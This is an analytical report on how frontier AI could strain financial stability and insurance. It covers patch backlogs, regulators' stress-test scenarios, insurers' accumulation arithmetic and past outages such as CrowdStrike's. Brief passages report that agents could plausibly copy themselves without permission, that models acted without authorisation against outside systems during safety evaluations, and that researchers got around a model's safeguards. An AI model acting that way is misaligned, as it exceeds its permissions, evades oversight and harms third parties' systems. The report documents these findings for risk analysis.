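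If each driver can be either fast or slow, there are eight combinations, but the Bank describes only three cases. It leaves out, for example, the combination in which AI improves quickly and firms adapt slowly, but providers keep the best models away from attackers. There would then be few attacks, and firms might conclude that their defences were good enough. If a model later leaked, they could be in the worst case within days.

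The scenarios also contain no quantities, such as the number of fixes per month or how many months attackers take to catch up. A firm that wants to test itself has to supply these.

### How defence can become a common shock

Consider an illustrative firm that used to receive 80 fixes a month from its suppliers and could install 100. After the jump it receives 400. By hiring staff and automating some tests, it raises its capacity to 200. Its backlog after t months is

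(400 − 200) × t = 200t,

which is 1,200 fixes after six months. If the firm installs fixes in the order they arrive, a fix that arrives at that point will wait another six months. Even if the flow then dropped back to 80 a month, the firm would need ten more months to catch up.

Installing fixes can also cause outages. If 0.5% of changes cause one, the firm's outages rise from 0.4 a month (80 × 0.5%) to 1 a month (200 × 0.5%). The firm has more outages and more unfixed flaws than before, even though it has doubled its capacity. If it could install all 400 fixes, it would have two outages a month, or four if the rush made each change twice as likely to cause an outage.

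Sorting the fixes by urgency helps a great deal. If one in ten is urgent, the firm can install all 40 urgent ones each month and let minor ones wait. It has to leave urgent ones undone only when more than half are urgent. But AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The ESRB adds that firms assess each flaw separately, so sorting takes time and a flood of reports slows it down.

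By convention, a person who finds a serious software flaw often gives the maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing the flaw. Attackers then needed more time to develop a working attack, which gave firms longer to respond. The ESRB reports that frontier models can shorten the period between the first attack and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. Attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix. A firm that spends a week testing the fix is exposed during that week, but installing it immediately risks an outage.

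Suppose that 1,000 such firms all use the same suppliers and install their fixes on the same day. Most bad changes clash with something specific to one firm's systems and affect only that firm, but assume that one in 100 is faulty for every firm, a beta factor of 1%. All the firms would then go down together about once every 21 years before the jump (0.4 × 1% = 0.004 times a month) and about once every eight years after it (1 × 1% = 0.01 times a month).

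Before the jump, the firms would probably have installed each fix on different days. The first to install the faulty fix would have discovered the fault and warned the others, so the true risk would have been lower than once in 21 years. Fear of a fast attack removes this protection. Hurrying may be sensible for each firm, but when all of them hurry, none learns from another's mistake and a faulty fix becomes a common shock. Suppliers can restore some of the protection by releasing each fix to a few customers several hours early, though attackers who obtain a copy get the same head start.

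### How capable are the attackers?

The backlog problem requires only that people find many more flaws. How well AI can carry out attacks is less certain. AISI found that the latest models in spring 2026 could complete both of its hardest simulated attacks on company networks. One has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to the ESRB. Models released at the end of 2025 had completed only 34% of it on average.

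However, these were small networks that nobody was actively defending, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank unnoticed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in May that AI companies' leading internal agents plausibly had the means to set up copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. That study did not test hacking directly, but it suggests that agents at the time struggled to stay hidden and keep working in difficult conditions.

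The evidence of progress is also stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. On the Firefox test that Adrian and colleagues cite, Mythos scored far higher than the previous leader on the same task, which is good evidence of a real gain. Mozilla's counts of 271 and 22 flaws come from two separate projects, which may have differed in how much code they covered and how long they searched. The surge in fixes that spring may therefore partly reflect greater search effort, and a similar effort with older models might have found many of the same flaws. Whatever the cause of the surge, firms have just as many fixes to install, and the better evidence for a gain in exploiting flaws supports the ESRB's concern that they have less time to install them.

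Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier. Those figures predate Mythos, come from a company that sells protection and don't isolate the effect of AI. Martin reported that by September 2026, advanced models had also acted without authorisation against outside organisations' systems during safety evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the earlier results as limited to simulations, but they don't show how models fare against a bank's defences.

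### When investors revalue whole industries

A capability jump can also cause losses without a cyber attack, as in the sell-off of software shares in early 2026. In its July report, the Bank cites that episode and warns that AI advances may create correlations that lenders' and investors' stress tests don't yet include.

The loss could spread through private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. A hypothetical fund has lent £100 million to 50 companies, using £60 million from investors and £40 million borrowed from a bank. Fifteen of the companies make software, and they owe the fund £30 million in total. They sell to different industries, so past data suggest that they are unlikely to get into financial trouble at the same time.

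A new AI model that writes software then leads the fund to value its software loans 20% lower. The loss is £6 million, which is 10% of the investors' money because the fund still owes the bank the full £40 million. Some investors ask to withdraw. Few buyers want the software loans, so the fund sells other loans or stops making new ones. Companies outside the software industry, such as a furniture maker, may then be unable to borrow.

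The Bank reported that several private credit funds open to ordinary investors had faced high withdrawal requests, and that some had limited withdrawals. It attributed investors' weaker mood to concerns about the quality, valuation and liquidity of the loans, but didn't estimate how much fears about AI had contributed. A lower share price doesn't stop a software company from repaying its debts. The company would miss a payment only if it lost customers or couldn't borrow again when its loan fell due.

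The direction of the shock matters when designing a scenario. The Bank's current exercise on private markets, as Claims Journal describes it, includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback in AI's development. In July the Bank estimated that a sharp market correction led by AI shares could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). In both cases AI companies lose value, as they might if the technology disappointed investors. In a capability jump, AI improves faster than expected, so AI companies' shares might rise while software companies and their lenders suffer. A fund with large software loans and no AI shares could pass the Bank's exercise and still be in trouble after a jump.

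### How the ESRB and the IMF differ from the Bank

The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to CMS's *ESRB*. The ESRB's July note contains three scenarios, also without probabilities. They start from attackers and their motives rather than from drivers, as the Bank's do.

In one scenario, criminals use AI to steal from smaller banks, funds and cryptocurrency firms. The authorities have to put one bank into resolution, the procedure for a failing bank, and worried customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones. In another, a foreign state's intelligence services gain lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue normally while the intruders copy confidential information. In the most severe, a state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads false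 information to frighten the public and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in.

The ESRB's scenarios give a firm something more definite to rehearse, while the Bank's make it easier to see which assumption has changed. The espionage story is a useful warning for test designers, because an exercise that counts only outages and delayed payments would record no damage from it.

The ESRB also pays more attention than the Bank to whether defenders can get the models. In its July note, it reported that EU institutions could not rely on early access, and that Anthropic had revoked access to its latest models, citing US export controls. A bank that cannot use the best models to search its own software may adapt more slowly, however well it is run. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run, whereas the Bank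 thought in July that defenders might, for now, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers would. The Bank treated the outcome as dependent on its three drivers.

The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026) is closer to the ESRB. It argues that attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit flaws faster than firms can fix them. It says the danger was limited at the time because few people had access to the strongest models and because the financial industry's closed software was harder to attack than open-source code, but it expected both protections to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues, writing for the IMF a month later, give one reason to doubt the second protection. AI can find flaws in old or specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. Keeping the code secret may still help, but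 writing it in an obscure language probably helps much less than it did.

On 7 July, the day the ESRB and Bank reports appeared, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board, wrote to 110 banks. The letter gave them until the end of October to produce a "comprehensive action plan", according to a Financial Times story cited in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). This should encourage individual banks to prepare, but only comparing all 110 plans would show whether they count on urgent help from the same software supplier. Suppliers' own patching is also a concern. In December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on large technology companies' poor patching.

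### The tests planned for December 2026 and 2027

The Bank of England will include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which summarises the Bank's November report. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking ability to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A separate exercise, scheduled for December 2026, will examine how the financial authorities would coordinate their response to several incidents at once.

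The 2027 scenario brings the Bank closer to the AI-specific testing that MPs requested, but it concerns threats from advanced AI, so it may leave out a faulty model like the one in the payments example. The Bank has also set up a forum where regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms with access to advanced models share what they learn. This could help the Bank choose realistic numbers for the test.

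If the 2027 test begins on the day of the attack, it will miss the months beforehand, when fixes arrive faster than firms can install them. The damage from a capability jump depends heavily on those months. A designer could tell every firm to assume that 400 fixes arrive each month for six months, then have an attacker exploit one flaw that many of them have not yet fixed. Firms would have to report which fixes they had postponed, which suppliers they expected to call and how many outages they had caused by rushing. Combining the answers would show whether they had all postponed the same fix.

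The test could also examine recovery from a more destructive attack. In July the Bank raised the possibility of requiring stronger arrangements for the most critical services, such as rebuilding a system from nothing in an isolated environment and keeping a stand-in system that can provide a minimum service.

The 2027 operational test may not cover the revaluation of whole industries. The Bank has another exercise for that, the system-wide exploratory scenario, which traces a shock through banks, funds and other investors. AI turmoil was among the options for the next one in October 2026, but the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal. If separate exercises cover cyber attacks and falling asset values, a bank could pass both by relying on the same cash. In one it would lend the cash to customers whose payments had stopped, and in the other it would use it to meet withdrawals by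 worried depositors. A single model release could require the bank to do both in the same week.

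## How do insurers estimate losses that hit many clients at once?

An insurer backs all its policies with the same capital, which works as long as few clients claim at the same time. An illustrative insurer might have 5,000 policies that each pay up to $2 million. If every client has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount, and the claims are independent, the insurer can expect 50 claims a year, costing $100 million. It would receive more than 69 claims, costing more than $138 million, in only about one year in 200. If each client pays a $30,000 annual premium, the insurer collects $150 million a year, which is enough to pay even 69 claims.

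Now suppose that 30% of the clients depend on one AI model, and that 20% of those make a full claim when it fails. The event costs

5,000 × 30% × 20% × $2 million = 300 × $2 million = $600 million,

which is four years' premiums. Insurers call the total they could owe after one event their accumulation.

A rare event can be expensive to insure even if its average cost is low. If this failure happens once in 50 years, it costs an average of $12 million a year, or $8,000 for each of the 1,500 dependent clients. But the insurer needs the full $600 million in the year the model fails. If investors want 8% a year for putting that much money at risk, their return adds $48 million a year, or $32,000 per dependent client. The full price is then $40,000 a year per dependent client, which is more than the client pays for all its other risks. Four-fifths of that price is for capital. A large insurer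 that also covers hurricanes could charge less, because the same capital can back both risks if they are unlikely to happen at the same time.

### Which assumption drives the answer?

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any of them changes the answer by 10%. The inputs with the largest possible percentage errors therefore matter most. The ranges below are illustrative, and each row changes one input while the others stay the same.

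| Input | Base case | Range | Cost of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 5,000 | Known | $600 million |
| Limit per policy | $2 million | Known | $600 million |
| Share of clients that depend on the model | 30% | 15–60% | $300 million to $1.2 billion |
| Share of those that claim | 20% | 2–60% | $60 million to $1.8 billion |
| Average claim, as a share of the limit | 100% | 15–100% | $90 million to $600 million |

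The insurer can look up the number of policies and their limits. It can ask clients which models they use, though some won't know what their suppliers use. The share of clients that claim has the widest range because it depends on the fault. A one-hour outage might lead to hardly any claims, while a model that gives bad tax advice for months might lead to hundreds.

The number of claims and their size also tend to rise together, since a longer fault increases both. If 2% of the dependent clients claim 15% of their limits, the event costs $9 million. If 60% claim their full limits, it costs $1.8 billion, or 200 times as much.

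### How a catastrophe model works

For storms and earthquakes, insurers replace such guesses with a catastrophe model, which works in five steps:

1. The model simulates an event, such as a hurricane of a certain strength and path.
2. It works out the footprint, for example the wind speed at each insured building.
3. It applies a vulnerability curve, which gives the damage a type of building suffers at that wind speed.
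4. It applies the terms of each policy, such as the part of the loss that the client bears.
5. It adds up what the insurer owes.

The modeller repeats this for thousands of simulated events, each with its own frequency, and can then estimate the loss to expect once in 200 years.

In an AI version, the event might be a faulty update to a shared model, and the footprint would be the clients that use the model and what they use it for. An insurer can see only part of that footprint from outside. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum explain in *Machine State of Mind* that a scan of a company's systems can establish that it uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. Questionnaires help a little, but the answers go out of date as companies change how they use AI. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum work for CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers.

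Vulnerability is even harder to estimate. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a faulty AI model has no obvious scale of severity comparable to a hurricane's wind speed. Modellers also have no published claims record to use. By May 2026 two specialist sellers of AI liability insurance, Armilla and AIUC, had been in business for less than two policy years. The reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses from that business.

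Public reports of AI incidents are a poor basis for estimating these losses. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found none that involved model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although seven insurance products covered it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent danger, but only three products covered it. Insurers may be covering the wrong risks, but drift may also be underreported, because it is slow and undramatic and a company that suffers from it has little reason to report it.

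Policy terms are the best-documented step, and they can magnify an error made earlier. Suppose a client loses $300,000 for every hour its systems are down. Its policy ignores the first eight hours, leaves the client to bear the next $500,000 of losses and pays no more than $2 million. After a 10-hour outage the insurer pays

2 × $300,000 − $500,000 = $100,000.

For a 20-hour outage, the same calculation gives $3.1 million, so the insurer pays the $2 million limit, which is 20 times what it would pay for an outage half as long. If the model stays online but gives wrong answers, a policy that covers only downtime may pay nothing, while one that covers bad professional advice may have to pay.

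### The disaster scenarios that Lloyd's requires

Insurers can also estimate the loss from a single prescribed event without a full catastrophe model. Lloyd's requires this of its syndicates, the pools of capital that take on insurance risk in its market. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 compulsory scenarios. Nine are natural disasters, such as a Florida windstorm or a Japanese earthquake, and the others are terrorism and cyber risks. Every syndicate reports its estimated loss from each scenario, and Lloyd's monitors the total. Lloyd's can add up these estimates because all syndicates use the same prescribed events.

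The 2026 list has no separate AI scenario. A second list of six specialist scenarios, such as satellite and liability risks, doesn't have one either, and syndicates report those only if the estimated loss is large enough. A syndicate could count some AI failures under cyber or liability. It could also use one of the two scenarios it must define itself, which are for large potential losses that the other scenarios miss.

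The choice matters because Lloyd's limits the losses that syndicates can estimate under the prescribed scenarios. Under its 2026 guidance, a syndicate that uses its own capital model must keep its estimated loss within 80% of its capital requirement plus forecast profit, and within 30% after reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy). For the $600 million event, a syndicate's capital requirement and forecast profit would have to total at least $750 million. At that minimum, it could bear no more than $225 million itself, so reinsurers would have to cover at least $375 million.

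These limits apply to the two self-defined scenarios only if a syndicate uses Lloyd's standard model. A syndicate with its own model that uses one of these scenarios for an AI failure must estimate the loss, but doesn't have to keep it below a set share of its capital. From 2027, Lloyd's will collect a written description of every self-defined scenario, which should show how many syndicates have chosen AI. But the estimates can't be added up to a market total if one syndicate imagines a three-day outage and another a year of bad medical advice. To get a market total, Lloyd's would have to prescribe an AI event itself.

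### The $3.5 trillion cyber attack

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies produced a much larger estimate. They modelled nine disasters across 107 countries, including a cyber attack on a major payments system. Lloyd's (2023) estimates that the attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity. The mildest version would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion.

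Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which allows for how unlikely the attack is. It gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over five years, but also calls them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make those percentages roughly the chances for a single year. The percentages add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is about $138 billion. If they are yearly chances, $140 billion is the expected loss for each year, and anyone who takes it as the five-year total will understate the risk about fivefold. The yearly reading is supported by the project's glossary, which gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss.

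Lloyd's states that this research does not replace or inform its compulsory scenarios. The research estimates lost economic output, most of which is uninsured. Cyber insurers worldwide collected just over $9 billion in premiums in the year before the study, about a 390th of the estimated $3.5 trillion loss. To estimate its own losses, an insurer would need to know which of its clients the attack would hit and what their policies cover. The scenario also concerns an attack on payments, so insurers can't use it to estimate losses from a faulty AI model. However, its method of adding up one event's damage across countries would suit the failure of a model that companies use worldwide.

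### Frameworks from firms that sell to insurers

Two of the best-known attempts to describe AI catastrophes come from companies with something to sell. CyberCube (2026) launched its framework on 1 September. It sorts AI losses into six families:

- legal exposure from the way a model was designed or trained, such as copyright claims
- wrong output that a person then relies on
- wrong decisions that an AI system makes by itself
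- physical harm, for example from a robot or a self-driving car
- attacks that use AI or exploit its weaknesses
- failures in the AI supply chain, such as an outage, a compromised model or a withdrawal

The supply-chain family includes some of the most systemic events, because one failure can affect every user of a model. Laux and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and which returned on 1 July. A client that relied on the model might struggle to claim for losses while it was unavailable, because there had been no malfunction or attack.

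The framework includes a grid of the six families against 11 types of policy, in which insurers mark each combination as covered, unclear or excluded. This could help an insurer notice that one event would trigger several of its policies. But the report contains no probabilities or estimates of loss, although its subtitle refers to a framework for "quantifying" AI risk, so insurers still have to find every number in the accumulation calculation elsewhere.

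*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a March 2026 white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, warns that a critical flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated clients at once, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. The paper advises reinsurers to measure their exposure to shared models and limit the total they could owe. Hill and Pocock wrote it in association with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance.

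That advice follows from the arithmetic, regardless of who gives it. The paper's evidence of a growing gap in insurance should be read more cautiously. The paper reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, to nearly eleven times the earlier number. Generative AI was barely in use in 2021, so almost any later number would be a large percentage increase. A count of lawsuits also doesn't show what insurers paid or whether many claims arose from the same fault.

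In June, Gallagher Re said that existing tests of AI models focus on measured performance and were not designed for insurers (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Without independent access to the models, insurers may simply charge extra for their uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

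### What underwriters expect

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's, surveyed its members. It drew up 65 scenarios and collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios received enough answers to report, between 6 and 19 each. The LMA scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for how likely it seemed and for how large a claim could be, then multiplied the two scores.

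| Scenario | Likelihood | Size of claim | Overall, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a firm's clients bad advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction stops a firm's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| AI designs or makes a faulty product | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

Across all scenarios, only 18% of the underwriters' responses rated clients' management of AI risk as inadequate. But many respondents found the questions hard to answer, because insurers collect little information on how clients use AI and have few AI claims to study. The survey also predates the jump in AI's hacking ability in spring 2026.

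The size scores measure how much of a policy's limit one claim might use up, so they are relevant to the last row of the earlier sensitivity table. For the AI malfunction, 37.5% of respondents expected a claim of no more than 15% of the limit, which would reduce the $600 million event to $90 million at most. Another 25% thought a claim could reach the full limit. All the percentages for this scenario are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight people answered and that two of them made up the 25%.

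The survey does not show how many clients would claim together. The LMA's list of scenarios originally included two about the accumulation of losses, one for property insurance and one for liability and similar risks, but the LMA removed both. A systemic failure of automated vehicles stayed on the list but was not among the four scenarios with enough answers. The respondents' modest concern is therefore about individual claims, and an underwriter could share it and still fear 300 such claims in one week.

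### Silent cover and exclusions

The $600 million figure may also leave out policies that were not sold as AI insurance. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers might have to pay for losses it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. They had the same problem after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when companies claimed for cyber losses on policies written without such losses in mind. Lloyd's then required insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

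Suppose that 100 of the 300 claiming clients also bought professional indemnity insurance, which covers bad advice, from the same insurer. If each claims a further $5 million under that policy, the insurer owes another $500 million. An insurer that had checked only its cyber policies would be prepared for $600 million but owe $1.1 billion.

Which losses count depends on the wording of each policy. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as a kind of software, so AI falls within the definition of a "computer system" in many of its standard cyber clauses. A clause that excludes or covers cyber losses may therefore do the same for AI losses.

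Many American insurers are now removing doubt about whether their policies cover AI losses by excluding them. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so by April 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions that year, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but these figures do not show how many policies contain one. Some insurers are adding explicit AI cover. CFC, a specialist insurer, added it to seven product lines in June 2026. CSIS reports that the limits on such specialist products reach only $25–50 million per client.

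Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken some public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They offered cover in 53% of these, excluded the threat in 20% and left the matter unclear in the rest. The researchers relied partly on marketing material, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit. Every combination counts equally in these percentages, so a niche product weighs as much as one that thousands of companies buy.

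### Is the failure of a shared model insurable?

Among the threats they examined, Leung and colleagues say the clearest new limit to what insurers can cover is dependence on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. They test it against six traditional conditions for an insurable risk: losses should be accidental, possible to estimate, independent of one another, limited in size, affordable to insure and not deliberate. In their view, losses from the failure of a shared model are not independent, limited in size or affordable to insure. They found no product that publicly covered the combined losses of many clients.

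The objection about size seems overstated. Each policy has a limit, so the insurer in the example can owe at most $10 billion on its 5,000 policies, or $3 billion on those that depend on the model. Silent cover can make the maximum hard to find, but there still is one. The objections about independence and affordability are stronger, given the $40,000 price.

It is also debatable how new the problem is. Laux and colleagues think reliance on a shared AI model still largely fits within cyber insurance, which already deals with cloud outages. They see more novelty in AI that gives advice and acts by itself. For a plain outage they are probably right, since 300 claims cost the same whether a model or a cloud service has failed. A model that gives wrong answers is a harder case because it can lead to claims under several kinds of policy, some long after the fault.

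Insurers who think the risk is bearable can point out that they already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which also hit many clients at once. They do so by limiting how much they could owe. In the example, the insurer could cap its payout for the failure of a shared provider at $500,000 per client, which would cut the loss from $600 million to $150 million. It could also accept fewer clients that rely on the same model. Halving their share from 30% to 15% would reduce the loss further, to $75 million. Munich Re's performance guarantees work partly this way, with a limit on each guarantee and regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early.

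These controls protect the insurer more than its clients. With the $500,000 cap, the 300 clients recover $150 million of at least $600 million in losses and bear at least $450 million themselves. Under a full exclusion, the clients bear the whole loss. Limiting the number of clients that use one model is also difficult when most of the market uses the same few providers.

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to share the loss more widely, in the order in which they expect them to develop:

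1. Providers promise to compensate deployers for certain claims, as some already do for copyright.
2. Deployers arrange a second model that can take over.
3. Companies in one industry form a mutual insurer, which pays for small losses and buys protection against large ones.
4. Insurers share large losses through a reinsurance pool.
5. Investors buy catastrophe bonds, on which they lose money if a specified event occurs.
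6. The government pays for losses above a certain level.

A pool reduces insurers' risk only if its members' clients depend on different models, or if it can pass some of the loss to outsiders. If ten insurers each face a $600 million loss from the same model and form a pool, the pool faces a loss of $6 billion.

Catastrophe bonds bring in outside money, but they need a trigger that everyone can observe. A bond that pays when a provider is offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave bad advice for a month. Government support could cover the largest losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a scheme in stages, but Leung and colleagues expect little political will for one until a large AI loss has occurred.

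They also say they would conclude that the correlation problem was smaller than it looks if a major provider's failure caused losses for many clients without seriously disrupting the insurance market.

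## What can past outages tell us about AI failures?

Insurers have no published record of claims from the failure of a shared AI model, so they and supervisors use other events as stand-ins. Most are outages of ordinary software, with well-known causes and roughly known costs. A stock-market crash and a government order are also useful because they resemble parts of an AI failure that an ordinary outage lacks.

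### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates to recognise new attacks. In February 2024 the company added a detection feature that expected 21 inputs, but the code that fed it supplied only 20, and nobody noticed for five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests, and the first few updates to use the feature, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July an update required the software to check for a specific value, and the computers crashed when it tried to read the missing input.

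A checking program had approved the update because it also assumed that all 21 inputs existed. CrowdStrike then released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers. The faulty file was separate from the AI models in the same product, but an AI provider could make both mistakes. A model can pass thousands of tests and still have a fault if none of the tests includes the case that triggers it.

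How widespread the CrowdStrike outage appears depends on which group is counted. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. But Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An insurer's losses would therefore have depended heavily on whether it covered small shops or airlines.

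CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, and 90% of systems were working again 19 hours later, according to figures that CyberCube cites. Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not fix computers that had already crashed. A technician had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Recovery was possible because the cause was obvious within hours and the machines worked normally once the file was gone.

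The last machines took much longer to recover. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how many of the crashed machines had recovered. If half of all the machines had crashed, 97% online would mean that only 94% of the crashed ones were back. Scenario designers who use this recovery curve should allow for that.

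### How the early loss estimates compared with later ones

Estimates of the insured loss appeared within days. The head of Beazley, a large cyber insurer, expected it to be in the low single-digit billions of dollars, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*. The other main estimates were lower. Several of them come from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) and the trade news site Artemis.

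| Estimate by | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Cyber insurance worldwide |
| Coalition | $270 million or less, to $960 million | Cyber insurance in the US |

Parametrix's range covers only Fortune 500 companies, while Guy Carpenter's covers the whole world. If Parametrix's minimum of $540 million was right, the worldwide total was at least that high, which rules out the bottom third of Guy Carpenter's range.

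Insurers received few claims from the CrowdStrike outage. Araullo, in *Cyber reinsurance market expands amid new capacity and competition*, reports the broker Lockton Re's view that insurers' losses were below the early estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion. A year after the outage, people in the industry described its financial effect as negligible and the event as a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*. The exact cost is still disputed. In July 2026, an insurer was arguing in court that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage because others had already compensated the airline in full, according to Patti (2026) in *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

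Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of this. Some companies had no cover. Many others had policies with a waiting period, typically four to 12 hours, and got their systems back before it ended. If repairs had taken two days longer, far more of them could have claimed. An insurer that uses the insured loss from CrowdStrike to predict losses from an outage with a slower recovery will therefore get too low a figure.

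CyberCube thought the event might be the largest single loss in the roughly 20-year history of cyber insurance, but rated it as a loss to expect once every two to six years. Both can be true because the market used to be much smaller, so the same outage would once have cost insurers far less. For the same reason, 20 years of losses in dollars can't confirm the rating.

### Outages at cloud and AI providers

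On 20 October 2025 two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tried to update the same data at the same time, and a large part of its cloud stopped working. The magazine Actuarial Review reports that the effects lasted up to 12 hours. *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, by Mican for the risk modeller Moody's, gives a figure of about 14 hours. Customers that had prepared a copy of their systems elsewhere could switch to it. The rest could do little but wait for the repair.

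CyberCube estimated that the outage hit more than 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, or about $540 to $8,300 per organisation. The top of the range is 15 times the bottom because nobody knew how many customers would claim, the same input that caused the most trouble in the accumulation example. CyberCube leaned towards the low end because it expected AWS to reimburse customers and thought many would not bother to claim for so short an outage, according to Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025).

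Moody's used the outage to check its model of how heavily different industries depend on the cloud. This is a sensible use of a single event, since a modeller can compare the firms that stopped working with those the model predicted would stop. But Mican warns against treating a run of mild events as evidence that severe ones have become less likely.

A working AI model can also become unreachable. In November 2025 an important file at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and directs traffic to them, unexpectedly doubled in size and spread through its network. The Week's *Blackouts* reports that the failure took down ChatGPT, a New Jersey transit app and Downdetector, a site people use to check whether other sites are down. Cloudflare's chief executive at first suspected an attack, so the cause of an outage may be unclear even when the outage is obvious. A deployer whose backup model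 also relied on Cloudflare could have lost access to both models.

OpenAI had a longer failure of its own on 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT and its other services malfunctioned for most of the day. OpenAI said a routine operating system update had cut many of its servers off from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed.

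Partial failures like this lead to retries, as rejected payments did in the fraud-screening example. If a quarter of requests fail and software retries each one until it succeeds, a provider that has just lost servers has to handle a third more traffic. A scenario for an AI outage should specify how deployers' software responds to failed requests, because thousands of programs with the same retry rule can delay the provider's recovery.

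### A working model withdrawn by government order

In June 2026 deployers lost access to two working AI models because of a US government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June it received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

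The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, but deployers lost access whether or not it was right.

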